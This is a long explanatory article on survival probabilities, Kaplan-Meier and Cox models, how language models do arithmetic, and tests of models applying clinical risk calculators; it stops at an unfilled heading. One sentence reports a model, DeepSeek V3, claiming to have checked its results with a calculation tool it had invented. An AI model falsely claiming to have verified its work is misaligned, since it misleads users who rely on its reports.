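# Machine learning and survival probabilities: exact calculation, learned estimates and the limits of clinical outcome data

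## Survival probabilities, and the difference between calculating and estimating them

A survival probability is the chance that a patient is still alive at a given time after a stated starting point, such as diagnosis, surgery or admission to intensive care. Doctors use these probabilities to weigh the burden of a harsh treatment against its likely benefit, and patients ask for them too. In cancer research, most come from two statistical methods, the Kaplan-Meier estimate of 1958 and the Cox model of 1972. Researchers now also train neural networks on patient records to produce survival curves, and a doctor or patient can describe a case to a language model and ask for a percentage.

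A survival probability can be calculated or estimated. Calculating it means putting a patient's values into an existing formula and working out the answer. When nobody has a formula, or nobody knows whether it suits the patient, the probability has to be estimated from what happened to earlier patients. The two tasks go wrong in different ways, and a system can do one well and the other badly. The definitions and two worked examples below explain the difference.

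### Survival, hazard and events

Statisticians write the survival probability as S(t), the probability of surviving from the starting point to time t. If t counts years from diagnosis, S(5) = 0.64 means a 64% chance of being alive five years after diagnosis. S(t) starts at 1 and can only stay level or fall. The event is the outcome the analyst is timing, which here is usually death. Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part I*, a tutorial for cancer researchers, note that the same methods apply to the time from remission to relapse. When the event is death, they prefer to count death from any cause, which nobody can misclassify, rather than death from one disease.

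The hazard is the rate of death at a given moment among those still alive. Unlike the survival curve, it can rise as well as fall. Clark and colleagues illustrate this with 825 women diagnosed with ovarian cancer in Edinburgh during the 1990s. About a third died within the first year, so the hazard was high at the start, and it declined afterwards. The survival curve kept falling, steeply at first and then more gently, to 29% at five years.

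The hazard and the survival probability determine each other. If H(t) is the hazard added up from the starting point to time t, the survival probability is exp(−H(t)), where exp is the exponential function. A steady hazard of 0.1 per year adds up to 0.5 over five years, and exp(−0.5) is about 0.61. Survival is 61% rather than 50% because the hazard applies only to people who are still alive, and there are fewer of them each year.

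### Follow-up that ends before the event

If every patient were observed until death, counting would give S(3). But some patients move away or stop attending, and many are still alive when the study closes. Statisticians call it censoring when follow-up ends before the event. A censored patient's record gives only a lower bound on their survival time.

Suppose a clinic follows five patients after an operation. One dies at year 1 and another at year 3. The other three are still alive when their follow-up ends, at years 2, 4 and 5. What is three-year survival?

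Two of the five patients died by year 3 and two were alive after it. The fifth was last seen at year 2, so their status at year 3 is unknown. Counting that patient as alive gives 3/5, or 60%. Doing this routinely produces figures that are too high, since some patients last seen at year 2 will die before year 3. Dropping the patient gives 2/4, or 50%, but ignores the fact that they survived the first two years, during which one of the five died.

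Kaplan and Meier's *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations* (1958) set out the standard way to estimate survival when some observations are incomplete. They credit the idea to a 1912 paper by Böhmer that later writers had overlooked. The analyst divides the period at each death, calculates the share of patients still under observation who survive each interval, and multiplies the shares together.

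| Year | Under observation just before | What happens | Share surviving | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | one death | 4/5 | 80% |
| 2 | 4 | one follow-up ends | no change | 80% |
| 3 | 3 | one death | 2/3 | 53% |
| 4 | 2 | one follow-up ends | no change | 53% |
| 5 | 1 | one follow-up ends | no change | 53% |

Three-year survival is 4/5 × 2/3 = 8/15, or 53%. The lost patient counts in the first fraction, where the record is complete, but not in the second, where the outcome is unknown. This is equivalent to counting the lost patient as two thirds of a survivor, since (2 + 2/3)/5 is also 8/15. Two thirds is a sensible guess for someone alive at year 2, because two of the three patients who remained under observation survived past year 3, but only if people who leave follow-up face the same later risk as people who stay. Clinical data often don't meet this condition.

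With five patients, the three answers differ by at most ten points, but the gap can be far larger. Kaplan and Meier imagine a test of 100 items, of which 70 fail in the first year and 15 more in the second. A second batch of 1,000 items goes on test a year later, and when the analyst has to report, 750 of those have failed and 250 have survived their only year. Across both batches, 280 of 1,100 items survived the first year, or 25.5%. Of the 30 items followed through the second year, 15 survived it, or 50%. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimated two-year survival of 12.7%. Dropping the 250 items with short follow-up would leave 15 survivors out of 850, or 1.8%, which Kaplan and Meier call "an absurd result". Counting all 250 as two-year survivors would overestimate survival at 24%.

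The method also gives no estimate beyond the end of follow-up if the patient followed longest is still alive. In the clinic's data, the longest follow-up ends at year 5 with the patient alive, so six-year survival could be anything from 0 to 53%. Even so, the method has become the usual way to report survival in medicine. According to *Edward L. Kaplan and the Kaplan-Meier Survival Curve*, a history of the method, more than 70% of clinical oncology papers use it.

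### From a group's curve to a patient's number

A Kaplan-Meier curve gives everyone in the group the same probability, so a 45-year-old with a small tumour and an 80-year-old with a large one both get 53%. Separate curves for different kinds of patient can address this, but with several characteristics to consider, the groups soon become too small to use.

Cox (1972), in *Regression Models and Life-Tables*, proposed a way round this. All patients share one baseline hazard, which may take any shape over time. Each patient's own hazard is the baseline multiplied by a fixed number, exp(linear predictor), where the linear predictor is a weighted sum of the patient's values. Because survival depends on the hazard through an exponential, multiplying the hazard means raising the survival probability to a power:

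S(t) = S₀(t)^exp(linear predictor)

Here S₀(t) is the baseline survival probability, the one that belongs to a patient whose linear predictor is zero.

In an invented model, the baseline patient is 60 years old with no spread to the lymph nodes and has a five-year survival probability of 0.80. Each year of age above 60 adds 0.03 to the linear predictor, and spread to the nodes adds 0.4. A 70-year-old with affected nodes then has a linear predictor of 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7. The exponential of 0.7 is 2.01, so this patient's hazard is about twice the baseline at every moment. Five-year survival is 0.80^2.01, or about 64%.

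Rounding the exponent to 2 makes the power easier to understand. A patient with twice the hazard in effect has to survive the baseline danger twice, so a baseline survival probability of 0.80 becomes 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64. Doubling the risk of death from 20% to 40% would instead give a survival probability of 60%, which is too low, and the error grows as baseline survival falls. If baseline survival were 30%, doubling the 70% risk of death would give an impossible 140%, while the formula gives a survival probability of about 9%.

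A linear predictor of 0.7 puts this patient at higher risk than one who scores 0.2, and for some purposes that ranking is enough. To give a survival probability, the formula also requires a baseline. Burk, Zobolas and colleagues (2024) therefore distinguish rankings from probabilities in *A Large-Scale Neutral Comparison Study of Survival Models on Low-Dimensional Data*. When a model produced only a ranking or a linear predictor and they did not construct probabilities from it, they scored it on ranking alone.

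### What can be checked and what cannot

Getting from 0.80 and 0.7 to 64% is calculation. It has one right answer, which anyone with a calculator can confirm in a few seconds. An answer of 60% or 71% is wrong, and we can show that without waiting five years for patient outcomes.

The 0.80, the 0.03 and the 0.4 are estimates. Both the weights and the baseline in Cox's model are unknown, and an analyst has to infer them from earlier patients. To estimate the weights, the analyst compares each patient who died with everyone else still under observation at that moment, then chooses the weights that make the observed pattern of deaths as probable as possible, given who could have died at each point. Different records would give different weights. The estimate for this 70-year-old also depends on whether the patient resembles the people in the records closely enough for their experience to apply.

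An error in the baseline or the weights can easily matter more than a slip in the arithmetic. The original 64% was calculated correctly from a baseline of 0.80 and weights that added up to 0.7. If the patient's hospital does better than the ones that supplied the data, and its true baseline is 0.85, the right figure is 72%. If the baseline of 0.80 is right but the weights should have added up to 0.9, the right figure is 58%.

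Estimating a survival probability also involves arithmetic, so the use of a formula does not distinguish it from calculating one. The Kaplan-Meier rule gives exactly 8/15, or about 53%, for the clinic's five records, but that figure is a very weak estimate for the next patient to have the operation. Kaplan and Meier's formula for the uncertainty gives a standard error (roughly, how far such an estimate typically lands from the truth) of about 25 percentage points. Computing 8/15 to more decimal places would not reduce that error. Even the 25 is rough, because the formula is an approximation meant for larger samples.

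The clinic would learn very little about its forecast by waiting to see whether the 70-year-old lives, because a single outcome can contradict only a forecast of exactly 0% or 100%. If the patient is alive after five years, that fits a forecast of 64%, but it also fits 90% or 20%. If the patient dies before then, that fits 64% too, since the forecast allowed a 36% chance of death.

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) observe in *Outcome Indistinguishability* that five-year survival after a cancer diagnosis, unlike a die roll, cannot be repeated for the same patient to count how often it happens. They also offer a thought experiment that applies directly to patients. If half of all patients were certain to survive, the other half were certain to die, and no feasible test could tell them apart, a forecast of 50% for everyone would match the outcomes as well as any practical method could. Observation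 would never refute that forecast, even though each patient's true probability was either 0 or 1. Outcomes alone therefore cannot settle whether a patient's true chance of survival was 50%.

A model's survival estimates can be checked against the outcomes of a large group of patients. If a model gives each of a thousand patients a 64% chance of survival and only 400 survive, its estimates were too high on average. This check, known as calibration, can't show whether 64% was right for any one patient, because a group that averages 64% may include some patients with a 90% chance and others with a 30% chance.

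More data also does not turn estimation into calculation because a patient's risk depends on which predictors the model uses. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a model's risk for an individual as the probability in the subgroup of people with the same values on the model's predictors. Every patient belongs to many such subgroups. Adding kidney function to the model, or removing tumour size, puts the patient in a different subgroup with a different risk, and neither figure is necessarily wrong.

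Barreñada and colleagues measured how much defensible risk estimates for the same patient can differ. They predicted whether an ovarian tumour was malignant rather than whether a patient would die, but the estimation problem is the same. They set aside 100 real patients and trained 59,400 models for each of several training-set sizes, using synthetic records modelled on real ones. The models differed in the statistical method, how the researchers defined certain measurements and handled missing values, which of three hospitals the training data represented, and the random sample of patients. Each model then estimated the risk for the same 100 patients.

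With 10,000 training patients and only the random sample varying, the middle 95% of estimates for one patient typically spanned about 4 percentage points. When the other choices varied as well, the average span was 39 points, and for one patient it was 99. The models' average ability to tell malignant from benign tumours hardly changed between the two comparisons. The spread can occur without any arithmetic errors, because it came from choices that developers make once for a published model and that readers never see varied. Some of the 594 combinations of choices were presumably better than others, so 39 points should not be read as the uncertainty of the best available model. However, the spread does show that a patient can't tell from a single percentage how much the estimate would have differed under other choices.

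### Algorithms, neural networks and language models

A computer can be used at either stage. NIST, the US standards institute, defines a deterministic algorithm as one that, "given the same inputs, always produces the same outputs". A short program for the Cox formula is an example. It multiplies each value by its weight, adds the products, takes the exponential and raises the baseline to that power. A deterministic program can still be wrong. If someone mistypes a weight, the program returns the same wrong answer every time it is given the same inputs. But a person wrote the steps, and another person can read them and find the mistake.

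A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights (these are not the weights in a Cox model, though they do a similar job). During training, the network processes examples, and whenever its output is wrong an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between its units (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report*). Once training ends and the weights are fixed, a network can be as deterministic as any other program. Unlike the Cox program, however, it gets its behaviour from examples and not from steps that someone wrote out, so its users have to test whether it computes a given formula or only something similar.

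A language model is a neural network trained to predict text one token at a time. Tokens are the units into which software splits text before the model processes it. Microsoft's *Understanding tokens* explains that they may be whole words, parts of words or single characters, and that the splitting method varies by model. A number such as 0.638 may therefore reach the model with each digit as a separate token or with several digits in one token. The model computes a probability for every candidate next token, and the software around it picks one, often with some randomness. This is one reason the same question can get different answers on different occasions. Bengio and colleagues still listed this inconsistency among the shortcomings of leading systems in February 2026.

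When someone gives a language model the 0.80 and the 0.7 and asks for five-year survival, the model may generate "64%" as a continuation of the text, or it may pass the numbers to a calculator program that developers have connected to it and copy the result. The two replies can look identical. If the user gives only a description of a patient and no formula, there is no set calculation to carry out, and the percentage is an estimate based on what the model learned in training.

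Whether a learned system can calculate survival probabilities reliably is a separate question from whether the data can support an estimate of them. Tests can answer the first question, because every calculation has a correct value to compare with the system's output, and a few lines of ordinary code already produce that value without error. The answer to the second depends on how many deaths the records contain, how long patients were followed, and why each patient received the treatment they did. More accurate calculation doesn't help with these limits, and more flexible models may not help much either. Burk and colleagues compared a range of statistical and machine-learning methods, though no deep neural networks, across 34 datasets and found none that significantly outperformed the Cox model.

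## Exact algorithms and learned approximations of arithmetic

A deterministic program can still give wrong answers, as the Cox program with a mistyped weight did. People often trust calculators over language models with arithmetic because calculators are deterministic and language models usually aren't, but determinism alone doesn't justify that trust. Giving the same answer every time, being right on the tested inputs and being right on every input are separate properties.

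### Repeatable answers and correct answers

A language model's output is repeatable, at least in principle, under greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token instead of picking one at random. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) ran five small language models this way on 16,991 multiplication problems. One model, Qwen3.5-2B, got 56.4% right, and running the test again would reproduce the same 7,400 or so wrong answers.

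Rounding can have the same effect in an ordinary program. *LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal web test of how well language models multiply, used JavaScript to calculate the expected answers. The hardest problem was 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. The product has 18 digits, but JavaScript's ordinary numbers hold only about 16 digits, so the program rounded the result and the answer key was wrong.

Knowing that a procedure is right on every input requires reasoning about its steps. This is easy for long addition, where each column involves two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, making 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible cases. If the procedure handles all 200 correctly and always passes the carry to the next column, it gives the right sum for numbers of any length, so there is no need to test long numbers.

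Without such an argument, testing cannot rule out functions that differ only on untested inputs. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, use an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Their answers fit both ordinary addition and an invented operation, "quus", which gives the usual sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. No test on numbers below 57 can distinguish the two, although 68 + 57 is 125 under addition and 5 under quus.

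Trained networks can fail in a way similar to quus, the contrived function Kripke used to make a point about meaning. Barman and colleagues further trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, on sums of numbers with up to 15 digits. It got 94.4% of new sums within that range right, but only 0.1% with 16 or 17 digits and none with 18 or 19. A larger model, Lucie-7B, trained on up to 30 digits, fell from 98.6% within its range to 13.6% with 31 or 32 digits and 2.3% with 33 or 34. Both models used greedy decoding, so their answers involved no random sampling.

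### Whether a network can calculate exactly

Some people draw a stronger conclusion from results like these, that neural networks can't calculate exactly at all. They argue that a network works with continuous quantities, outputs probabilities and learns from a finite set of examples, whereas a sum has one exact answer.

A language model can produce exact answers from continuous quantities. With greedy decoding, it writes each digit of a sum by choosing the most probable token. If the correct digit is 7, the model outputs 7 whether it gives that digit a probability of 60% or 99.9%. Internal errors change the output only when they are large enough to make another digit more probable.

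The computer scientist Dimitris Papailiopoulos maintains a public contest to find the smallest transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, that can add two 10-digit numbers. Entrants may set the network's adjustable numbers by hand or train them. The smallest hand-set entry on the leaderboard has 10 of these numbers and the smallest trained one has 62, and both got every test sum right. Attention layers, which let the computation at each position in a text draw on other positions, line up the digits in the same column. Other layers add them, and the carry passes along as the network writes the answer one digit at a time. Papailiopoulos describes the hand-set entries as a constructive proof that a transformer can represent addition.

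Training can find an exact procedure too, under favourable conditions. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, trained a network with 321 weights to multiply binary numbers. The input is a grid containing the product of every pair of digits, one from each number. At each step the network updates every cell using only that cell and its eight neighbours, then rounds the result to a whole number, which removes small errors before they build up. Repeating the step moves the products into their proper columns and passes the carries along. Wei trained the network on numbers of 2 to 6 binary digits, and it then got every test product right at lengths up to 4,096 binary digits, or more than 1,200 decimal digits.

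Wei made the task much easier by putting the digit products into the grid in advance and arranging the cells so that each step of long multiplication involved only neighbours. Five other networks, including transformers, learned to predict a single step perfectly from the same grid, but all of them failed when they had to repeat the step on larger grids. The perfect score was also measured on only 50 random pairs at each of the longer lengths. A proof that the trained network is always correct looks feasible, however. Under the correct rule no cell ever holds a value above 3, so a computer could check the network on every possible neighbourhood, much as a person could check the 200 cases of long addition.

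### What training finds and what tests can show

Training is less dependable when nobody has arranged the problem to suit the network. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on 80,800 examples of multiplying two four-digit numbers, then tested them on 1,000 others. A two-layer transformer and a 12-layer one each got fewer than 1% of the products right, and longer training didn't help. About 81% of the individual digits were correct, so scoring digit by digit would have greatly overstated the networks' ability to multiply.

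The transformers failed on the middle digits, which are hard because they depend on many digit products. In 47 × 36, the units column gives 7 × 6 = 42, so we write 2 and carry 4. The tens column gives 4 × 6 + 7 × 3 + 4 = 49, so we write 9 and carry 4. The last column gives 4 × 3 + 4 = 16, and the answer is 1,692. Each running sum contains everything from the earlier columns that is required for the next one. With two four-digit numbers, the fourth digit from the right depends on ten digit products. The transformers learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one early in training, and the third from the right later, but they never learned the four in between.

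Bai and colleagues found two ways round this. The first was to include the written steps of each multiplication in the training examples, then remove them in stages until only the question and the answer remained. A two-layer transformer trained this way got 100% of the test products right. The second was to train the network to predict the running sum for each column as well as the digits of the answer, which took the two-layer transformer to 99%. A network of that size can therefore represent four-digit multiplication, but standard training had reached weights that handled the easy digits and made no further progress.

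The University of Chicago's news article about the study, *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, states that a model gets stuck "no matter how long it trains or how large it scales". This goes beyond the evidence, because both transformers in the study were small, and Bai and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model with two billion weights reached 95%.

Even when training appears to succeed, the network may have learned something that only agrees with addition on the test. In the 10-digit contest, an entry scores 100% if it correctly adds 10,000 random pairs and 10 hand-picked edge cases, out of 10²⁰ possible pairs. If a network makes no mistakes on 10,000 random pairs, we can be 95% confident that its error rate on other random pairs is below about 0.03%.

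Some kinds of sum almost never come up at random. For a carry to travel through all ten columns, the units have to add up to 10 or more, which happens 45% of the time, and each of the other nine columns has to add up to exactly 9, which happens 10% of the time. The chance that 10,000 random pairs include even one such sum is about 1 in 200,000. A network that failed on all of them would almost certainly pass a purely random test, so Papailiopoulos includes the longest carry chains among the edge cases.

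Some neural networks calculate exactly. Good test results make it more likely that a particular trained network does, but this can only be proved if the network is simple enough for someone to work out what it does.

### How language models represent and add numbers

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) examined how three mid-sized language models add, using all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 77%, 81% and 98% of the sums right. A language model represents each token as a long list of values, and the lists for numbers followed a regular pattern. One component rises steadily as the number grows. Others trace circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers, and a circle combined with the steady rise forms a helix.

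The circles let a model add by rotation. On the circle with period 10, a number's position corresponds to its last digit, like the hand of a clock with ten hours. Adding 7 and 8 moves the hand seven tenths of the way round and then another eight tenths, so it stops at 5, the last digit of 15. The circle with period 2 shows whether the answer is odd or even, and the larger circle and the steady rise give its approximate size. Together, these identify the answer as 15. Kantamneni and Tegmark traced this "Clock" algorithm in most detail in the model GPT-J. Some attention layers copy the two numbers' helices to the end of the question, later layers combine them into the helix for the sum, and the last layers convert that into scores for the possible answers.

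To test whether the models depend on the helix, the researchers replaced a model's internal values for the first number in a sum with values calculated from the helix for a different number. In GPT-J, this raised the score of the answer to the sum with the substituted number by 7.2 points, nearly as much as copying in the model's own values for that number (8.3). The helix worked less well for division and for multiplying by 1.5, so the models probably use other patterns for those operations.

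Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined individual neurons, the small units that make up a layer. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers were enough to account for most of the correct answers. The great majority responded to a simple pattern. When the question is 226 − 68, for instance, one neuron detects subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180 and slightly raises the score of every number in that range. Other neurons respond when one of the two numbers in the question falls in a certain range. No single neuron works out 158, but 158 fits more of the active patterns than any other number. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

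The two accounts may describe the same mechanism at different levels, because a neuron that detects a range or a last digit could get that information from the helix. Neither looks much like long addition, but the question isn't settled. Bolton and colleagues cite work that found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in models that process a three-digit number as one token.

Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, compared eight models from three families and found wave-like patterns with the same main frequencies in all of them. When they pushed the internal values of three models towards the ideal wave pattern for the right answer, they corrected up to 30% of the multiplication errors and 42% of the division errors. Nobody could use this method to repair a model's arithmetic, because it requires knowing the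 right answer beforehand, but the result is evidence that blurred patterns cause some of the errors.

However, a clear internal pattern isn't enough for reliable addition. Barman and colleagues retrained Llama-3.2-1B with extra signals about digits and carries. A simple classifier could then read the last digit of the sum from the model's internal values 85% of the time, up from 13%. Accuracy rose from 0.1% to 27% on numbers one or two digits longer than those in training, but was still only 0.1% on numbers three or four digits longer.

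### Where long sums go wrong

In *AI-rithmetic*, a Google study from February 2026, Bie, Dick and colleagues tested widely used models on much longer sums. For every length from 1 to 100 digits, they generated 100 pairs of random numbers, asked each model for the sum and told it to write just the answer. They graded leniently, accepting a reply with several numbers if one of them matched the sum exactly. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew for every model working without code, and most already made errors at 20 digits.

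Most of the errors were of two kinds. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if one had shifted sideways. The correct sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011, but moving the first number one place to the left gives 5,679,006. Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched a sum misaligned by up to ten places, which would happen by accident only about 0.002% of the time. In a close carry error, a column adds up to 9 and the model carries anyway, or it adds up to 10 and the model doesn't carry, as in 11 + 19 = 20.

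| Model | Errors of these two kinds | More frequent kind | Digits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | close carry | up to 3 |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | misalignment | up to 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | misalignment | 1 |

Misalignment seems to be connected with tokens. GPT-5 splits a number into tokens of three digits from the left, and any one or two remaining digits form a shorter token. The number 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7, which doesn't match the usual division into millions, thousands and units. GPT-5 was clearly more accurate when a number's length was a multiple of three, which leaves no short token. The most common misalignment also matched the length of a full token, at three places for Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o and one place for the Gemini models. But Bie and colleagues found more misalignment overall in the models with single-digit tokens, so long tokens can't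 be the whole explanation. Mixing tokens of different lengths may cause the problem.

For close carry errors, *The Shape of Addition* (2026) offers a mathematical model. Suppose a language model represents the carry into a column as a continuous value and then rounds it down. If the column to the right adds up to 12, the value is 1.2 and the carry is 1. If it adds up to 9, the value is 0.9 and the carry is 0. (Columns further right contribute smaller amounts, ignored here.) Some random noise with standard deviation σ disturbs the value before the rounding. If δ is the part of the value after the decimal point, the chance of a wrong carry is

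Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where Q(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z. The left-hand term covers noise that pushes the value below the whole number beneath it, and the right-hand term covers noise that pushes it up to the next one. With σ = 0.1, a value of 0.9 produces a wrong carry about 16% of the time and a value of exactly 1.0 does so half the time. For a value of 0.5, the chance is less than one in a million. Errors should therefore cluster where columns add up to 9 or 10, which is where Bie and colleagues found them.

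They also tested whether these slips occur independently. If they do, and the model gets each close carry wrong with probability p, the chance of a correct answer to a sum with n close carries is (1 − p)ⁿ. Roughly a fifth of columns involve a close carry, so sums of numbers with about 100 digits have about 20. With p = 1%, the model would get about 82% of such sums right (0.99²⁰), and about 37% of sums with 100 close carries. For the model to get 99% right with 20 close carries, p would have to fall to about 0.05%.

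To check the formula, Bie and colleagues selected sums with exactly 15 close carries and counted how many of those carries each language model got right before its first error. If errors are independent and each close carry has error probability p, the chance of exactly i correct carries before the first error is p(1 − p)ⁱ. The counts matched this prediction well for Gemma 3 27B and less closely for some of the other models, several of which made fewer errors at the last close carry than the formula predicts.

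The fit left out misaligned answers, in which one mistake makes most of the digits wrong. The formula also assumes that a slip stays in the answer, though a system that checks its work might find and correct it. The calculation still explains how a system that is nearly always right on short problems can be unreliable on long ones.

### Multiplication and newer models

The noise model works less well for multiplication, where a column can involve many products and the carries are larger. Bolton and colleagues fitted it to the errors of Qwen3.5-2B on two-digit multiplication, and it predicted them worse than a flat average would have. When Qwen got the tens digit wrong, the digit still had the correct parity 93% of the time, compared with about 44% expected by chance. That would make sense if Qwen's period-2 pattern still worked when finer ones failed, though the Llama and Gemma models in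 the same test showed no such effect.

Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were also close in size to the right ones, with a mean relative error of 1.1%. A model making this kind of error might give 99 × 55 as 5,425 instead of 5,445, which looks plausible. Such an error would be harmless for some purposes, since few decisions depend on whether a survival probability is 64% or 63%. But 1.1% is an average for one small model multiplying numbers of up to four digits. An answer with misaligned digits can be wrong by a factor of ten, and an answer that is far off can be stated just as confidently as one that is close.

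Larger models do better, and they have improved quickly. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, April 2026), a benchmark, measures the difficulty of a multiplication as the total number of digits times the number of non-zero digits. For 47 × 36 this is 4 × 4 = 16. The benchmark's fitted curve for GPT-5.4 implies an accuracy of about 99% for two three-digit numbers without zeros, 68% for two four-digit numbers and under 1% for two five-digit numbers. Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes in that range. Its accuracy began to fall only at a difficulty of around 360, which corresponds to a pair of ten-digit numbers. It produced at least ten times as much output as the other models, which suggests it worked through the problems at length.

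A June 2026 update to *LLM Mental Math* tested newer models on seven multiplications, five times each, including one with two nine-digit numbers. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 30 and Amazon Nova 2 Lite got 10. A year earlier, no model was credited with solving the nine-digit problem, but that run used a rounded answer key, so a correct answer would have been marked wrong.

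Thirty-five correct answers to seven questions are encouraging but limited evidence. Even if they had been 35 different random problems, a perfect score would be compatible with an error rate of up to about 8%. Several of the problems also use digits in sequence, such as 123,456,789, and their products may well appear in the training text. None of these tests covers the large models released in late 2026, so they don't measure how often today's best models get a multiplication wrong.

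### Written working and code

Addition is harder for a language model told to write only the answer than it is on paper. People add from right to left, but a model normally writes a number from left to right, so it has to work out every carry to get even the first digit right. For example, 49,999 + 50,000 is 99,999, but 49,999 + 50,001 is 100,000. A transformer performs only a fixed number of layers of computation for each token.

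Writing out the steps relaxes this limit. The model can start from the right and write down each carry, and every token it writes becomes input for the next. According to Wei, each generated token recovers one step of computation. In the formula above, writing out the steps should lower p because each step is simpler, but it also increases n because there are more steps to get right.

A reader can't assume that a model's written working explains its answer. Barman and colleagues gave several models an explicit rule for adding two numbers one column at a time and asked them to write out every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 sums right with five-digit numbers and 39 of 100 with 35-digit numbers. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct got 82 right with five-digit numbers and none with 35-digit numbers. Of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct five-digit sums, only 24 came with a correct sequence of steps, and the other 66 came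 with incorrect working.

Code execution makes a bigger difference because the language model writes a short program and an ordinary computer does the arithmetic. When Bie and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, its accuracy stayed close to 100% at every length up to 100 digits. The model used Python, which adds whole numbers of any practical length exactly, so the number of carries no longer matters. The remaining errors occurred when the model didn't run any code or copied the result incorrectly.

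A reply that mentions a calculation tool doesn't prove that one ran. In *LLM Mental Math*, DeepSeek V3 claimed to have checked its results with a "reliable computational tool" that it had made up. To confirm that a tool ran, a user has to look for the program and its output.

Survival formulas involve exponentials and powers, whose decimals usually go on forever, so even a correct program has to round. For the 70-year-old patient in the invented Cox model, a program calculates 0.80^exp(0.7) ≈ 0.638 using about 16 significant digits, so the rounding error is far too small to affect a percentage. When a language model writes the digits itself, there is no comparable limit on the error.

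Code would therefore be a better choice for arithmetic even if a future language model made no mistakes on any test. A few lines of code would take less computation to run, and people could read them and check that they are right for every input. When the formula is known in advance, it makes sense to write and test the program once and have the language model supply only the input values. If the model instead writes new code for each patient, it could get the formula wrong for any of them. Either way, the program will still calculate with a wrong value if the model misreads an age or laboratory result from the patient's record.

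## Applying a published risk formula to a patient's record

For the 70-year-old in the invented Cox model, we already had the formula, the weights, the baseline and the patient's values. A doctor usually starts with only the patient's record and looks up the formula, often on a website such as MDCalc. MDCalc collects clinical calculators, which are published formulas and scoring tables that turn a patient's values into a score or a risk.

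To calculate a patient's risk from their record, someone has to choose the right calculator and version, find the patient's values and convert their units, recall the formula, and do the arithmetic. Running code takes care of the arithmetic, but tests of language models on medical calculations show that much of the task remains.

### What a slip costs

The 70-year-old's linear predictor is 0.7, the sum of 0.3 for age (10 × 0.03) and 0.4 for spread to the lymph nodes. This gives a five-year survival probability of 64%. Small mistakes in the calculation change that figure by very different amounts.

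| Slip | Linear predictor | Five-year survival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 64% |
| Reading the age as 71 | 0.73 | 63% |
| Adding 0.3 and 0.4 to get 0.8 | 0.8 | 61% |
| Missing the spread to the nodes | 0.3 | 74% |
| Reversing the sign of the linear predictor | −0.7 | 90% |
| Using the full age instead of the years above 60 | 2.5 | 7% |

An extra 0.1 in the linear predictor raises the hazard by about 10.5% and lowers any patient's survival probability by at most 3.7 percentage points. The bound holds because the survival probability S changes with the linear predictor at the rate S × ln S, which is never larger than 0.37 in size. Reversing the sign of the linear predictor is much worse because a patient with twice the baseline hazard is then assigned half of it. The result of 90% is also believable, whereas a doctor might at least question the 7%.

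Choosing the wrong value from a record can cause as large an error as using the wrong formula. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) describes a test case about a 51-year-old man weighing 49 kg. His creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, was 1.0 mg/dL at an outpatient visit in July and 2.0 mg/dL at an emergency admission in August. The Cockcroft-Gault formula estimates kidney function in a man as (140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine), which gives 30 mL/min with the August value. The language model GLM-4.7 used the July value, which gives 61 mL/min, so even correct arithmetic would have doubled the estimate of his kidney function at admission.

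### MedCalc-Bench and its first results

*MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) is the most widely used test of this task. It covers 55 calculators that MDCalc lists as popular, of which 36 use equations and 19 add up points. Each of the 1,047 test cases consists of a patient note and a question that names the calculator, and the notes average more than 500 words. Most of the calculators don't predict survival, but several concern prognosis, and one, the Framingham ten-year risk score for coronary heart disease, is a Cox model.

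For most equation questions, an answer counts as correct if it is within 5% of the answer key. Point scores and dates must match exactly. That margin of 5% is fairly generous for a survival probability. If the answer key gives 63.8%, any answer from 60.6% to 67.0% is accepted, so the 61% in the table above would pass.

GPT-4 did best of the eight models tested in 2024. It was right 20.8% of the time when it gave only an answer, 37.9% when it wrote out its reasoning, and 50.9% when the prompt also included a worked example for the same calculator. Without the example, more than half of every model's errors came from not knowing the formula or scoring rules. With the example, that share fell below half, and a larger share came from misreading the note or making arithmetic mistakes.

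Khandekar and colleagues counted only the first error in each answer, so if a model recalled the wrong formula and then miscalculated, they recorded only a knowledge error. They used GPT-4 to classify the errors, and it was right in 89% of the 200 cases they checked by hand. The scores are now mainly of historical interest because far stronger models have replaced the ones tested. They also need some correction because many of the answers in the key were wrong.

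### Wrong answers in the key

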